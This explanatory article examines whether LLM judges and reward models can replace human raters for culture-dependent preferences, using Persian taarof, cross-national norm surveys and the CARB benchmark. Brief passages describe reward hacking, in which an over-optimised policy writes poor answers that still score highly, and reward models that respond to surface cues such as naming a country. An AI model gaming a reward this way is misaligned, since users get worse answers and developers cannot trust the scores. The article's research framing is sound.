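# Can AI judges stand in for people when the preferences depend on culture and context?

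## How a model's judgement becomes a training signal

In one of several rounds of training, developers adjust a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind a chatbot, according to judgements about which answers are better. Human raters supplied those judgements at first, but now a second language model, called an LLM judge, often does. Developers prompt or train the judge to score, rank or criticise answers. Judges are fast and cheap, and anyone can check their verdicts on a sum or a piece of code against the correct result. Many everyday questions have no such result, because the better answer depends on where the conversation takes place and who is in it.

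*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, with the example of an Iranian taxi driver who says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." Under taarof, the offer is a courtesy and the passenger should insist on paying. A rater unfamiliar with taarof may well find it gracious to accept with warm thanks and a little cold to insist on paying. Most Iranian raters would probably prefer the answer that insists. The study did not ask people to rank these two answers, but it did ask 33 people to respond to 30 scenarios from the same collection. Where custom called for taarof, native Persian speakers responded fittingly 81.8% of the time, heritage speakers 60.0% and non-Iranians 42.3%. The gap is wide, though each group had only eleven people.

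### From preference pairs to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they use those scores to train the first model further.

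In the taxi case, the developer samples two answers to the driver's offer and a rater marks the better one. The prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer together form a preference pair. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that raters' choices become the "human preferences" of the trained system, while a project manager or client often decides which values take priority.

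Raters can choose only among the answers in front of them. If the model produces four variations on "thank you", raters can't show that they would prefer an answer that insists. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this problem was common when they sampled sets of four answers from 21 language models. On average, 15% of the sets contained at least one answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that put economic and physical security first. When the researchers told a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

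Given enough pairs, the developer can train the reward model. It is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with an added layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. The link between numbers and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

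The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the insisting answer 1.5 and the accepting answer 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers insisting is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. The training loss, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out for this model, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.26 if the rater chose insisting and 1.46 if the rater chose accepting. In the second case, training pushes the two rewards towards each other.

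With many raters, the penalty is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who made that choice. In an invented example, 80% of Iranian raters and 30% of other raters prefer the insisting answer. If half the pool is Iranian, 55% of all raters prefer insisting, and the reward difference becomes ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 in favour of insisting. If only 20% of the pool is Iranian, the share drops to 40% and the difference becomes −0.41. The accepting answer now earns the higher reward because the mix of raters changed, while each group's preferences stayed the same.

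The last step trains the policy, the model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Developers need this penalty because the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized too strongly for it starts to produce badly written answers that still get high scores.

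Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the taxi driver, of which six accept and two insist. A reward model that scores replies by the rules of taarof gives each insisting reply 1 and each accepting reply 0. The average is 0.25, so the insisting replies score 0.75 above average and become more likely, while the accepting replies score 0.25 below average and become less likely. If all eight replies received the same score, the scores would not change the policy. For this reason, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which also samples eight responses per question, measures the share of groups with identical scores when it assesses a judge.

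A general politeness scorer would come close to that failure here. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Polite Guard, an open-source politeness classifier, on answers from Meta's Llama 3. The classifier rated 84.5% of the answers polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the same answers met the Persian expectation.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Gohari Sadr and colleagues applied DPO to the small 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a training set of 532 instances. On unseen scenarios that called for taarof, the share of fitting answers rose from 37.2% to 79.5%. On scenarios where taarof was out of place, it rose from 63.0% to 70.4%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse everything. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, wrote part of the training data, and the researchers filtered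 it by hand for quality and fit with Persian norms. The experiment suggests that a modest amount of suitable data is enough to teach this kind of norm, but it doesn't establish who or what can judge which data is suitable.

### Where a judge can enter

An LLM judge can replace the human rater at the labelling stage. It reads the driver's offer and both replies, then names the better reply. This produces a synthetic preference, meaning a label that no person gave to that item. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works this way, as does the preference stage of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on verdicts that a model reaches by applying written principles. Lambert reprints an influential judge prompt with instructions to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. None of these criteria settles whether the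 passenger should pay, so the verdict has to come from what the judge absorbed in its own training.

The judge can also score answers during reinforcement learning. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which a strong model first scored research reports against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular question. The developers used those scores and explanations to train a dedicated judge, which became the main source of reward. They also observed that agreement with human experts often depended more on the quality of the rubric than on the power of the judge model. In the taxi case, someone therefore has to know about taarof in time to write it into the rubric.

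Mistakes do more harm here than in a fixed set of labels. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that the optimisation loop can amplify even small systematic scoring biases. If a judge slightly overrates effusive thanks, the policy produces more of them, earns more reward and moves further in the same direction.

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the judge picks one to show the user. The policy itself doesn't change, so a mistaken pick affects only that conversation, unless the developer later trains the policy on the picks.

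Finally, a judge can evaluate the finished model. Its scores then affect training indirectly, because developers use them to decide which version to keep. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses smaller models as judges in training and a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, only for the final test. This separation guards against a policy that has learned the quirks of one judge, but not against an error that both judges share. If both rate accepting the free ride as more polite, the test score rises as the policy gets worse by Iranian standards.

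### Three tasks that look alike

Researchers use "cultural judgement" for at least three different tasks. The first is predicting what a population would say, such as what share of Iranians would expect the passenger to insist. The answer is a number that a survey can check. The second is judging as a member of that population would. The judge sees one pair of answers and must return the same verdict as an Iranian rater. A model may correctly predict that most Iranians expect insistence and still pick the accepting answer when a developer asks only which is better. There is some evidence that models have knowledge they do not apply by default. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated their scenarios into Persian and changed nothing else, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, rose from 36.6% to 68.6%.

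Checking answers against a written norm requires less of a judge than either of these tasks. In the taarof study, GPT-4 marked each answer, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of 50 sampled cases. The prompt told GPT-4 what the custom required, so the 94% measures how well it compared a reply with an instruction. The researchers drew the expectations from academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed them.

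A further question is whether an answer should follow the local norm. In one scenario from the study, a host in Iran presses chocolate on a guest who is full and has already declined more than once. The host then says they won't take no for an answer. By Iranian custom, the guest should accept, but one non-Iranian participant wrote an indignant refusal. A survey can establish the custom without settling whether a chatbot should advise the guest to follow it. Developers who turn local raters' labels into a reward take a position on that question, even if they haven't thought about it.

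The kind of question also affects who can answer it. A reference work can confirm a fact, such as that Iranians practise taarof. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, such as that the passenger should insist. Values concern what people hold important. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply offers the support of faith, and another offers a secular reassurance that healing takes time. Taste covers matters such as whether a plate of food looks good. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, note that Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. The wording of a question doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Lee and colleagues discarded a question about how appropriate a dark suit is for a law firm, because a dress-code manual could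 answer it in either country.

One well-informed local can settle a fact, and a handful can usually establish a norm, but values are harder because people in the same country disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and in every country found substantial groups on both sides of the two value dimensions they tested. A single rater, human or AI, therefore can't represent French people's views on how to console someone.

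A culturally specific preference tends to be shared within one society but not in another, while a context-dependent preference changes with the situation within a society. Taarof involves both. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting should accept, because a refusal could look disrespectful. In 30% of the taarof benchmark's scenarios, as in the tea example, taarof is not expected. The five models tested in 2025 got 76 to 93% of these right, compared with 34 to 42% of the scenarios where taarof was expected. A judge that had learned only the rule "Iranians decline offers" would instead fail the scenarios where the person should accept.

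### How researchers measure agreement

Judge fidelity is how closely a judge reproduces the judgements of a reference pool, the particular group of people whose ratings it is compared with. Several statistics measure fidelity, and the same judge can look much better on one than on another.

Correlation, usually Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Mean absolute error is the average distance between them in points on the scale. If people rate three answers 1, 3 and 5 and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 but the mean absolute error is a full point. The judge gets the order right but never uses the bottom of the scale. That may be harmless where training compares answers within a group, but a developer who used the scores to discard everything below 3 would keep the answer that people rated 1.

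Raw percentage agreement overstates how well a judge matches people when one label is common. If people and a judge each call 90 of 100 answers acceptable, they would agree on 82 by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, 82 agreements would give a kappa of zero. Weighted versions, for ratings on a scale, count a three-point disagreement more heavily than a one-point disagreement.

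Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction but works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they disagree as much as they would by chance. By convention, which Lee and colleagues follow, an alpha of at least 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one of at least 0.667 supports tentative ones. Researchers mostly use it to check whether the people in a pool agree with each other, because if they don't, there is no common verdict for a judge to reproduce. A high alpha within one group doesn't show whether another group would agree with it.

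The usual measures of how well a judge finds errors are precision, recall and F1. Suppose a native reader marks ten cultural mistakes in a long answer, and a judge flags eight passages, six of which are among the ten. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 6/8 or 0.75. Recall, the share of mistakes found, is 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, here 0.67, and it is low if either one is low.

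### The result that made judges popular

Much of the confidence in LLM judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes for the better ones, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time; random choice would give 50%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, and random choice would give 33%.

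The study also found that when GPT-4 was shown two very similar answers and their order was then swapped, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Its agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the competing models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. A year later *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on deliberately difficult pairs, and a judge built on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 56.57% overall.

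Zheng and colleagues' figures concern general chat in English. Some questions touched on culture, such as a request for a travel post about Hawaii, but the study did not compare raters from different societies. GPT-4 did not necessarily judge better than people just because it agreed with them more often than they agreed with each other. If nine raters in ten prefer the same answer to every question, two raters drawn at random agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random rater 90% of the time. If the tenth rater were the only Iranian in the pool, the judge could contradict that rater on every question about taarof and still have a 90% agreement rate.

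## Predicting everyday norms in one country and in ninety

An AI judge can apply Iranian expectations only if it learned during training what Iranians expect. Researchers can test this by asking a model to predict a population's average ratings in a survey. A research group in Sweden did this on a large scale, first for the United States and then for 90 societies, and got nearly opposite results.

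### 555 scenarios in the United States

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, paired 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to create 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They recruited 555 Americans, balanced by gender, age, education and political views. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers described the scale to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and asked it to estimate the average American respondent's rating for each scenario. They repeated this five times per scenario and averaged the estimates.

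GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings, a correlation of about 0.94. Their average error was 0.68 points, smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, which then beat 553 people. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These models beat between 96.0% and 98.7% of participants with rounded estimates, and slightly more without rounding. GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the four models but a larger average error than GPT-4.5 (0.81 points against 0.68), so it ranked the scenarios better but placed them less accurately on the scale.

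This test varies the situation while keeping the country fixed. Much of the task is predicting how people judge the same behaviour in a bar, a church and a lift. The results suggest that language models predict context-dependent norms in the United States very well.

The largest errors were on scenes that people seem to interpret differently from the model. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while Americans rated it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took this to mean reading hymns and scripture, while the model treated it as being absorbed in a book. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. The three newer models came within about a point of the human average on waving, but Claude Sonnet 4 underrated reading in church by more than GPT-4.5 did. Mumbling generally sounds bad but is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, and all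 four models rated it there at least two points too low.

The comparison with individual participants favors the models, because the models predicted the average while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of Americans rate an act 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so every person misses it by two points, even those who know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that a rating of appropriateness is partly an estimate of what other people think.

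In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), the group asked 320 people to estimate the population's averages for the same 555 scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme, right-or-wrong answers even when asked about the average. So the mismatch between the tasks doesn't account for the original result.

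The follow-up also found that the models' errors were similar from one run to the next and from one model to another, so averaging several models improved the estimates very little. Individual people made much larger errors, but their errors differed, so averaging their estimates cancelled many of them out. Combining estimates from people and models worked best. A developer who trains on estimates from several LLM judges to guard against the mistakes of one would therefore keep most of the mistakes the judges share.

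### The same task in ninety societies

The wider test uses the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected ratings of 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) from 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents answered in a local language between July 2023 and May 2024, using a six-point scale that the researchers coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the scenarios, and a society's average for one scenario is typically based on about 54 ratings.

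In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate these averages. The prompt named the society and otherwise followed the American study closely. The researchers explored GPT-5's results first, used them to form two hypotheses, and registered these publicly before running the other three models.

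GPT-5 appears in both studies, so its results allow the most direct comparison. In the United States, its unrounded estimates beat 99.1% of participants. Across the 90 societies, they beat 55% of a society's respondents on average, ranging from 5% in one society to 94% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 82%, and GPT-5.4 the lowest, 46%. The two surveys used different scales and scenarios, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but those differences can hardly explain so large a drop.

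### The size of differences and their pattern

A model can misjudge the size of cultural differences, making societies look more or less alike than they are. Separately, it can misjudge the pattern, misidentifying which societies are the permissive ones. In an invented example, three societies rate a behaviour −1, 0 and 1, from strictest to most permissive. Estimates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 get the pattern exactly right, with a correlation of 1, but show only half the real variation. Estimates of 1, −1 and 0 show the full variation, but their correlation is −0.5 because they make the strictest society the most permissive.

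Eriksson and colleagues measured magnitude by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages for each scenario. A ratio below 1 indicates compression, meaning that the model estimates smaller differences between societies than the surveys found. The average ratio was 0.43 to 0.49, so all four models' estimates varied, on average, less than half as much as the survey averages. They measured pattern by correlating the estimates with the survey averages across societies, again for each scenario. The average correlation was 0.23 to 0.33.

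Another way to read such a correlation is to take one scenario and pick two societies at random. The survey shows which of them finds the behaviour more acceptable, and the model's estimates imply an order as well. Assume that estimates and ratings are jointly normal, the usual bell-curve assumption for two related quantities. The difference between the two estimates and the difference between the two ratings then also have correlation r, and the model orders the societies correctly whenever these differences have the same sign. The probability of that is

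P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The chance of a correct order is 50% at r = 0 and 100% at r = 1. For GPT-5, r is 0.27, so arcsin(r)/π is 0.087, and adding 0.5 gives a chance of about 59%. Within one society, GPT-5's correlation with the survey averaged 0.86, so by the same formula it has about an 83% chance of correctly ordering two random scenarios.

| Model | Estimated differences as a share of measured differences | Correlation across societies | Chance of ordering two societies correctly | Correlation within a society |
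|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 59% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 58% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 57% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.87 |

Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the survey. A typical average is based on only about 50 raters, so even a model that gave every society's true average would reach a correlation of about 0.90 rather than 1. Correcting for this noise and for variation between a model's repeated answers raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. Correcting the compression ratio for survey noise raised it to between 0.47 and 0.54. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest corrected correlation, which gives it a 63% chance of ordering two societies correctly.

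Doubling estimated differences that come out at half their real size would correct the compression, but with correlations this low it would make the estimates less accurate. The best straight-line prediction multiplies each estimated difference by the correlation divided by the compression ratio, which for GPT-5 is 0.27/0.49, or about 0.55. If GPT-5 places a society 0.4 points above the worldwide average for a scenario, the survey will on average place it only about 0.2 points above. The estimates vary too little, but still more than their accuracy justifies. The low correlation is therefore a more serious fault than the compression, and rescaling can't fix it.

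### Why success in one country does not carry over

The two studies are compatible because societies mostly agree on which everyday behaviors are more appropriate than others. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* describes the variation between societies as relatively small, with the relative appropriateness of different scenarios similar around the world. Almost everywhere, for example, people find it more acceptable to talk in a park than to shout at a funeral.

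If a model ignored the society's name and always gave the worldwide average for the scenario, its estimates would still correlate strongly with local ratings in nearly every society, because each society's ranking resembles the worldwide one. Yet those estimates would contain no information about how societies differ. A correlation of 0.86 within a society therefore doesn't show that a model has much information specific to that society.

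A rough calculation suggests that a hypothetical model that gave every society the worldwide survey average for each scenario would be more accurate than the four real models, although it would need the survey data first. For a given scenario, the real models' estimates varied between societies with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 points. That is less than half the variation measured in the survey, so the survey's standard deviation must be somewhere near 0.6. The hypothetical model would then miss by about half a point, while the real models missed by 0.68 to 0.93 points.

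A judge compares two answers to a user in one place, so the within-society ranking is enough for the many pairs that raters from any country would label the same way. Iranian and American raters may well disagree about the better reply to the taxi driver's offer, but a judge that relies on what most of the world finds polite will pick the same reply for users from both countries.

### Kissing, flirting and talking

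Correlations for individual behaviours varied widely around the average. For kissing on the mouth, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 across societies, which gives a 71% chance of ordering two societies correctly. The correlation was 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking, barely better than guessing. Ranking the behaviours by correlation gives much the same order for the other three models.

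The survey asked some respondents whether a person who disapproved of a behaviour would see the main problem as vulgarity, lack of consideration or lack of sense. The more often they chose vulgarity, the better the models identified which societies disapproved. This was one of the two registered hypotheses, the other being compression, and both held in all three later models. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for how much societies differ on each scenario. Lack of consideration showed no such relationship, and lack of sense showed a weak one in the opposite direction.

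Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so more of these differences appear in the models' training data. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few mention where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. The explanation is plausible but rests on only 15 behaviours. If it is right, models will be weakest on the norms that locals take for granted and rarely write down.

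### Richer and poorer societies

Estimates were more accurate for more developed societies. To compare societies fairly, the researchers removed each model's general tendency to rate a society's norms too strictly or too leniently. The remaining error fell as the United Nations' Human Development Index rose, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 across 85 societies. GPT-5's average correlation within a society was 0.89 in the West and 0.78 in Africa.

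Two features of the survey could produce this gradient even if the models haven't learned more about rich countries. More developed societies tended to have norms closer to those of the other societies. Their ratings also had a wider spread between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, which brings them closer to the models' estimates because the models exaggerate that spread everywhere. When the researchers adjusted for both features, the gradient disappeared for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and shrank to a small remainder for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The adjustment isn't conclusive, because development and spread correlate too strongly (0.71) for a regression to separate their effects cleanly.

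A regional comparison in the study's supplement measures how far the models' estimates moved when a society differed from the average for a scenario. For each point of actual difference, the estimates moved 0.18 to 0.29 points in Western societies, 0.18 to 0.33 in African ones and 0.26 to 0.44 in Asian ones. So although the models had smaller errors in the West, they were no better at capturing what makes a particular Western society distinctive.

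### Asking in the local language

If models learned Turkish norms mostly from Turkish text, a Turkish prompt might bring out knowledge that an English prompt does not. In the taarof study, translation nearly doubled one model's accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues tested local-language prompts for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's own translations. The average correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. Local languages had a larger effect on compression, removing between 22% and 69% of the shortfall.

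More variation is an improvement only if it matches the measured differences between societies, and much of the new variation apparently did not. With Claude Opus 4.6, estimated differences rose from 41% to 82% of their measured size, but the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. A further experiment, which asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, suggests why. When GPT-5.4 was asked about each country in its own language, the differences between countries roughly doubled. When it was asked about all four in the same foreign language, the differences were on average no larger than in English. A model may give higher or lower numbers in one language than in another, whichever country the question is about. The added variation matched the surveyed differences somewhat better than before in two of the four models, but not in the other two. None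 of these changes was large compared with its margin of error.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner test because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so a model can distinguish the countries only by the name in the prompt, not by its language. For each model, the researchers calculated how much the estimated difference between the countries grew for each point of surveyed difference. Perfect estimates would give 1. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic prompts, so no model recovered the difference in either language.

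This probably explains part of the contrast with taarof, a custom closely tied to the Persian language. Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in many societies with different norms, so prompting a model in one of these languages doesn't identify which society's norms apply. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, a news report on separate research, describes a similar limit for moral values. Researchers surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted models in the local languages, but the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

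### When the prompt names no society

Developers often don't specify a country when they use an AI judge. To see which norms a model uses by default, Eriksson and colleagues removed the society's name from the prompt and compared the resulting 150 ratings with each model's ratings for the 90 named societies. For three models, the closest match was the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was Australia, followed by the United States. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also ranked near the top.

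The ratings matched the models' own picture of the United States. When the researchers compared the same ratings with people's actual answers in each society, Americans ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model. A judge given no instruction about culture may therefore apply something like an AI's idea of American manners, which can be wrong for Americans too. This is an inference about judges, because the study measured ratings of scenarios, not verdicts on chatbot answers.

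### Missing knowledge or a poor question

Eriksson and colleagues offer three explanations for compression, which can't be told apart using their data. The models may have little information about particular societies, they may have information that the prompts don't draw out, or they may be poorly calibrated and turn what they have learned into the wrong numbers.

Poor calibration can't explain all of the models' errors. The models didn't always give estimates that were too close together. Within one society, their estimates for different scenarios varied 1.33 to 1.58 times as much as the survey averages did. Compressing the estimates into too narrow a range also wouldn't explain the low correlations across societies, because compression leaves correlations unchanged.

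The choice between the other two explanations matters for training, because developers could build better judges by improving the prompts without new data from people, but someone would have to collect any information the models lack. The local-language results show that prompting accounts for some of the gap, but other changes to the prompt made little difference. The study tested one version that asked directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a society, without mentioning survey respondents, and another that used a scale from 0 to 100. No model's correlation exceeded 0.33 with either version on the 30 scenarios tested. The researchers did not try giving a model some of a society's real ratings as examples, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning first, so the study doesn't establish the best that these models could do.

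The human data also have a weakness, because the survey used convenience samples in which students made up 70% of respondents in the average society. A model that correctly estimated the norms of the whole population could score poorly if students' views differed from everyone else's. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with the students' ratings in 54 societies. The correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. The samples also matched nationally representative surveys fairly well on three values, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Representative data on the norms themselves would be a stronger test, but sampling seems unlikely to explain most of the failure.

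Evidence from another group suggests that compression depends on the subject. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, prompted GPT-4o mini, a small and older OpenAI model, to rate how justifiable actions such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence are, using the languages in which two international values surveys had been conducted in each country. The model's answers differed less than people's did between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and the rest of the world, but within each group they differed about as much as people's did. Its answers on tax evasion and bribery were almost uniformly negative in every language, while its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did. The study collected the model's own verdicts rather than its predictions, so it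 comes closer to what an AI judge does when nobody tells it whose view to take.

Models also have trouble predicting how norms change. For 26 of the societies, a survey from 2000 to 2003 covers 120 of the same scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models for present-day ratings and for ratings from twenty years earlier, then checked whether the implied change went in the right direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65% of the scenarios, and the other three models were right for 46% to 52%. Guessing that every norm became more permissive would have been right for 56%.

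Newer models might do better, but no one seems to have published a test of them by early October 2026. The paper came out in September, and its authors used several later models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to help prepare the code and manuscript but did not test them. GPT-5.4 did not improve on GPT-5 in magnitude or pattern, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-5 reasoned before every answer and GPT-5.4 never did.

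## Reward models tested on cultural knowledge, values and taste

A model that misjudges survey averages may still recognise the best of several answers shown side by side, which is closer to what a reward model does in training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this ability, the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB).

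### One right answer among four

CARB has 8,576 items. Each has a question and four answers, one of which counts as right, so random guessing scores about 25%. The benchmark covers ten cultures but labels them by language. The Arabic items, for example, represent Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan together, so the scores can't show whether a reward model distinguishes these countries.

The items fall into four domains. Knowledge items cover customs, such as what to do before entering a Japanese home. Values items use questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Language items deal mainly with idioms, and safety items with toxic text.

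To produce a right answer, the researchers gave a strong model a reference text about the relevant culture. To produce wrong answers, they gave three other models a text about a different culture, such as the United States or Mexico for a question about China. They then used software that measures similarity of meaning to check that the right answer resembled the correct reference and the wrong answers did not. The paper's summary of how the test was built lists this method only for knowledge and values. In the other two domains, models apparently answered without such texts.

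Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest average score, 76.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 75.9%. Both worked as generative reward models, which compare the answers in words before naming a winner. Among scalar reward models, the standard kind that outputs a single number, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did best with 73.0%. In English the scalar models did better, with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scoring 77.5% against 71.5% for Qwen3-235B. The highest score in any language was 85.3%, in German, while no model exceeded 70.4% in Arabic.

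Safety was the easiest domain, with most scores around 80%, and values was the hardest. Values may have been hardest partly because CARB accepts only one answer, even where people in the same country disagree. A chatbot trained on a reward that favors a single answer may present the majority's view as everyone's.

### Predicting the results of training

A benchmark for reward models is useful to developers if high-scoring reward models produce better chatbots. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether this holds for CARB using best-of-N selection. Four small language models each wrote 16 answers to every question, and each of 20 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The researchers then compared the reward models' ranking on CARB with their ranking by how well the picked answers did on three tests of cultural knowledge. Across the twelve combinations of language model and test,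 the rank correlations were between 0.34 and 0.83.

They repeated the comparison with *M-RewardBench* (2024), a general benchmark of about 2,870 items on chat, safety and reasoning, translated into 23 languages. M-RewardBench had found a significant gap between reward models' performance in English and in other languages, but it doesn't test cultural knowledge. Its correlations with the same results were only 0.02 to 0.41.

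In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy 17 times on data covering Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, with a different reward model each time. GPT-4o then rated the trained models' answers on two of the tests. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variance in these ratings, while their M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. When reporting the CARB result, Zhang and colleagues wrote "CARE", which is a dataset of answers rated by native speakers, but they evidently meant CARB.

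The difference between CARB and M-RewardBench depends heavily on one run. Its reward model scores 31.04% on M-RewardBench, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other 16 score between 59.86% and 91.69%. The table also lists it under the same name as another reward model, so a recording error seems likely. With all 17 runs, the published scores give M-RewardBench an r² of 0.02 on one test and 0.04 on the other. Leaving out the suspect run raises these to 0.35 and 0.23, while the values for CARB stay close to 0.66. CARB is still the better predictor, but M-RewardBench is more informative than the paper suggests.

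The comparison tests mostly cover cultural facts, and GPT-4o graded open-ended answers against a reference answer. The correlation therefore shows that CARB can identify reward models that help a chatbot give documented facts, but not that local people would prefer the chatbot's answers.

### Cultural content and surface features

A reward model can pick the right answer for a poor reason, such as its mention of China by name. To find out what influences the scores, Zhang and colleagues altered 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish cultures. One original answer said that Chinese people value collectivism and close family ties. The researchers changed those values to individualism and personal space but kept the word "Chinese". They also made three versions with the original content, one without the word "Chinese", one in another language and one with different wording.

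A good reward model should react strongly to the changed content and much less to the surface changes. Of the ten reward models tested, the three with the highest CARB scores in their categories (one scalar and two generative) did so. The other seven reacted more to the surface changes than to the content. A policy trained on one of these seven might learn to mention the user's country more often without learning anything about it.

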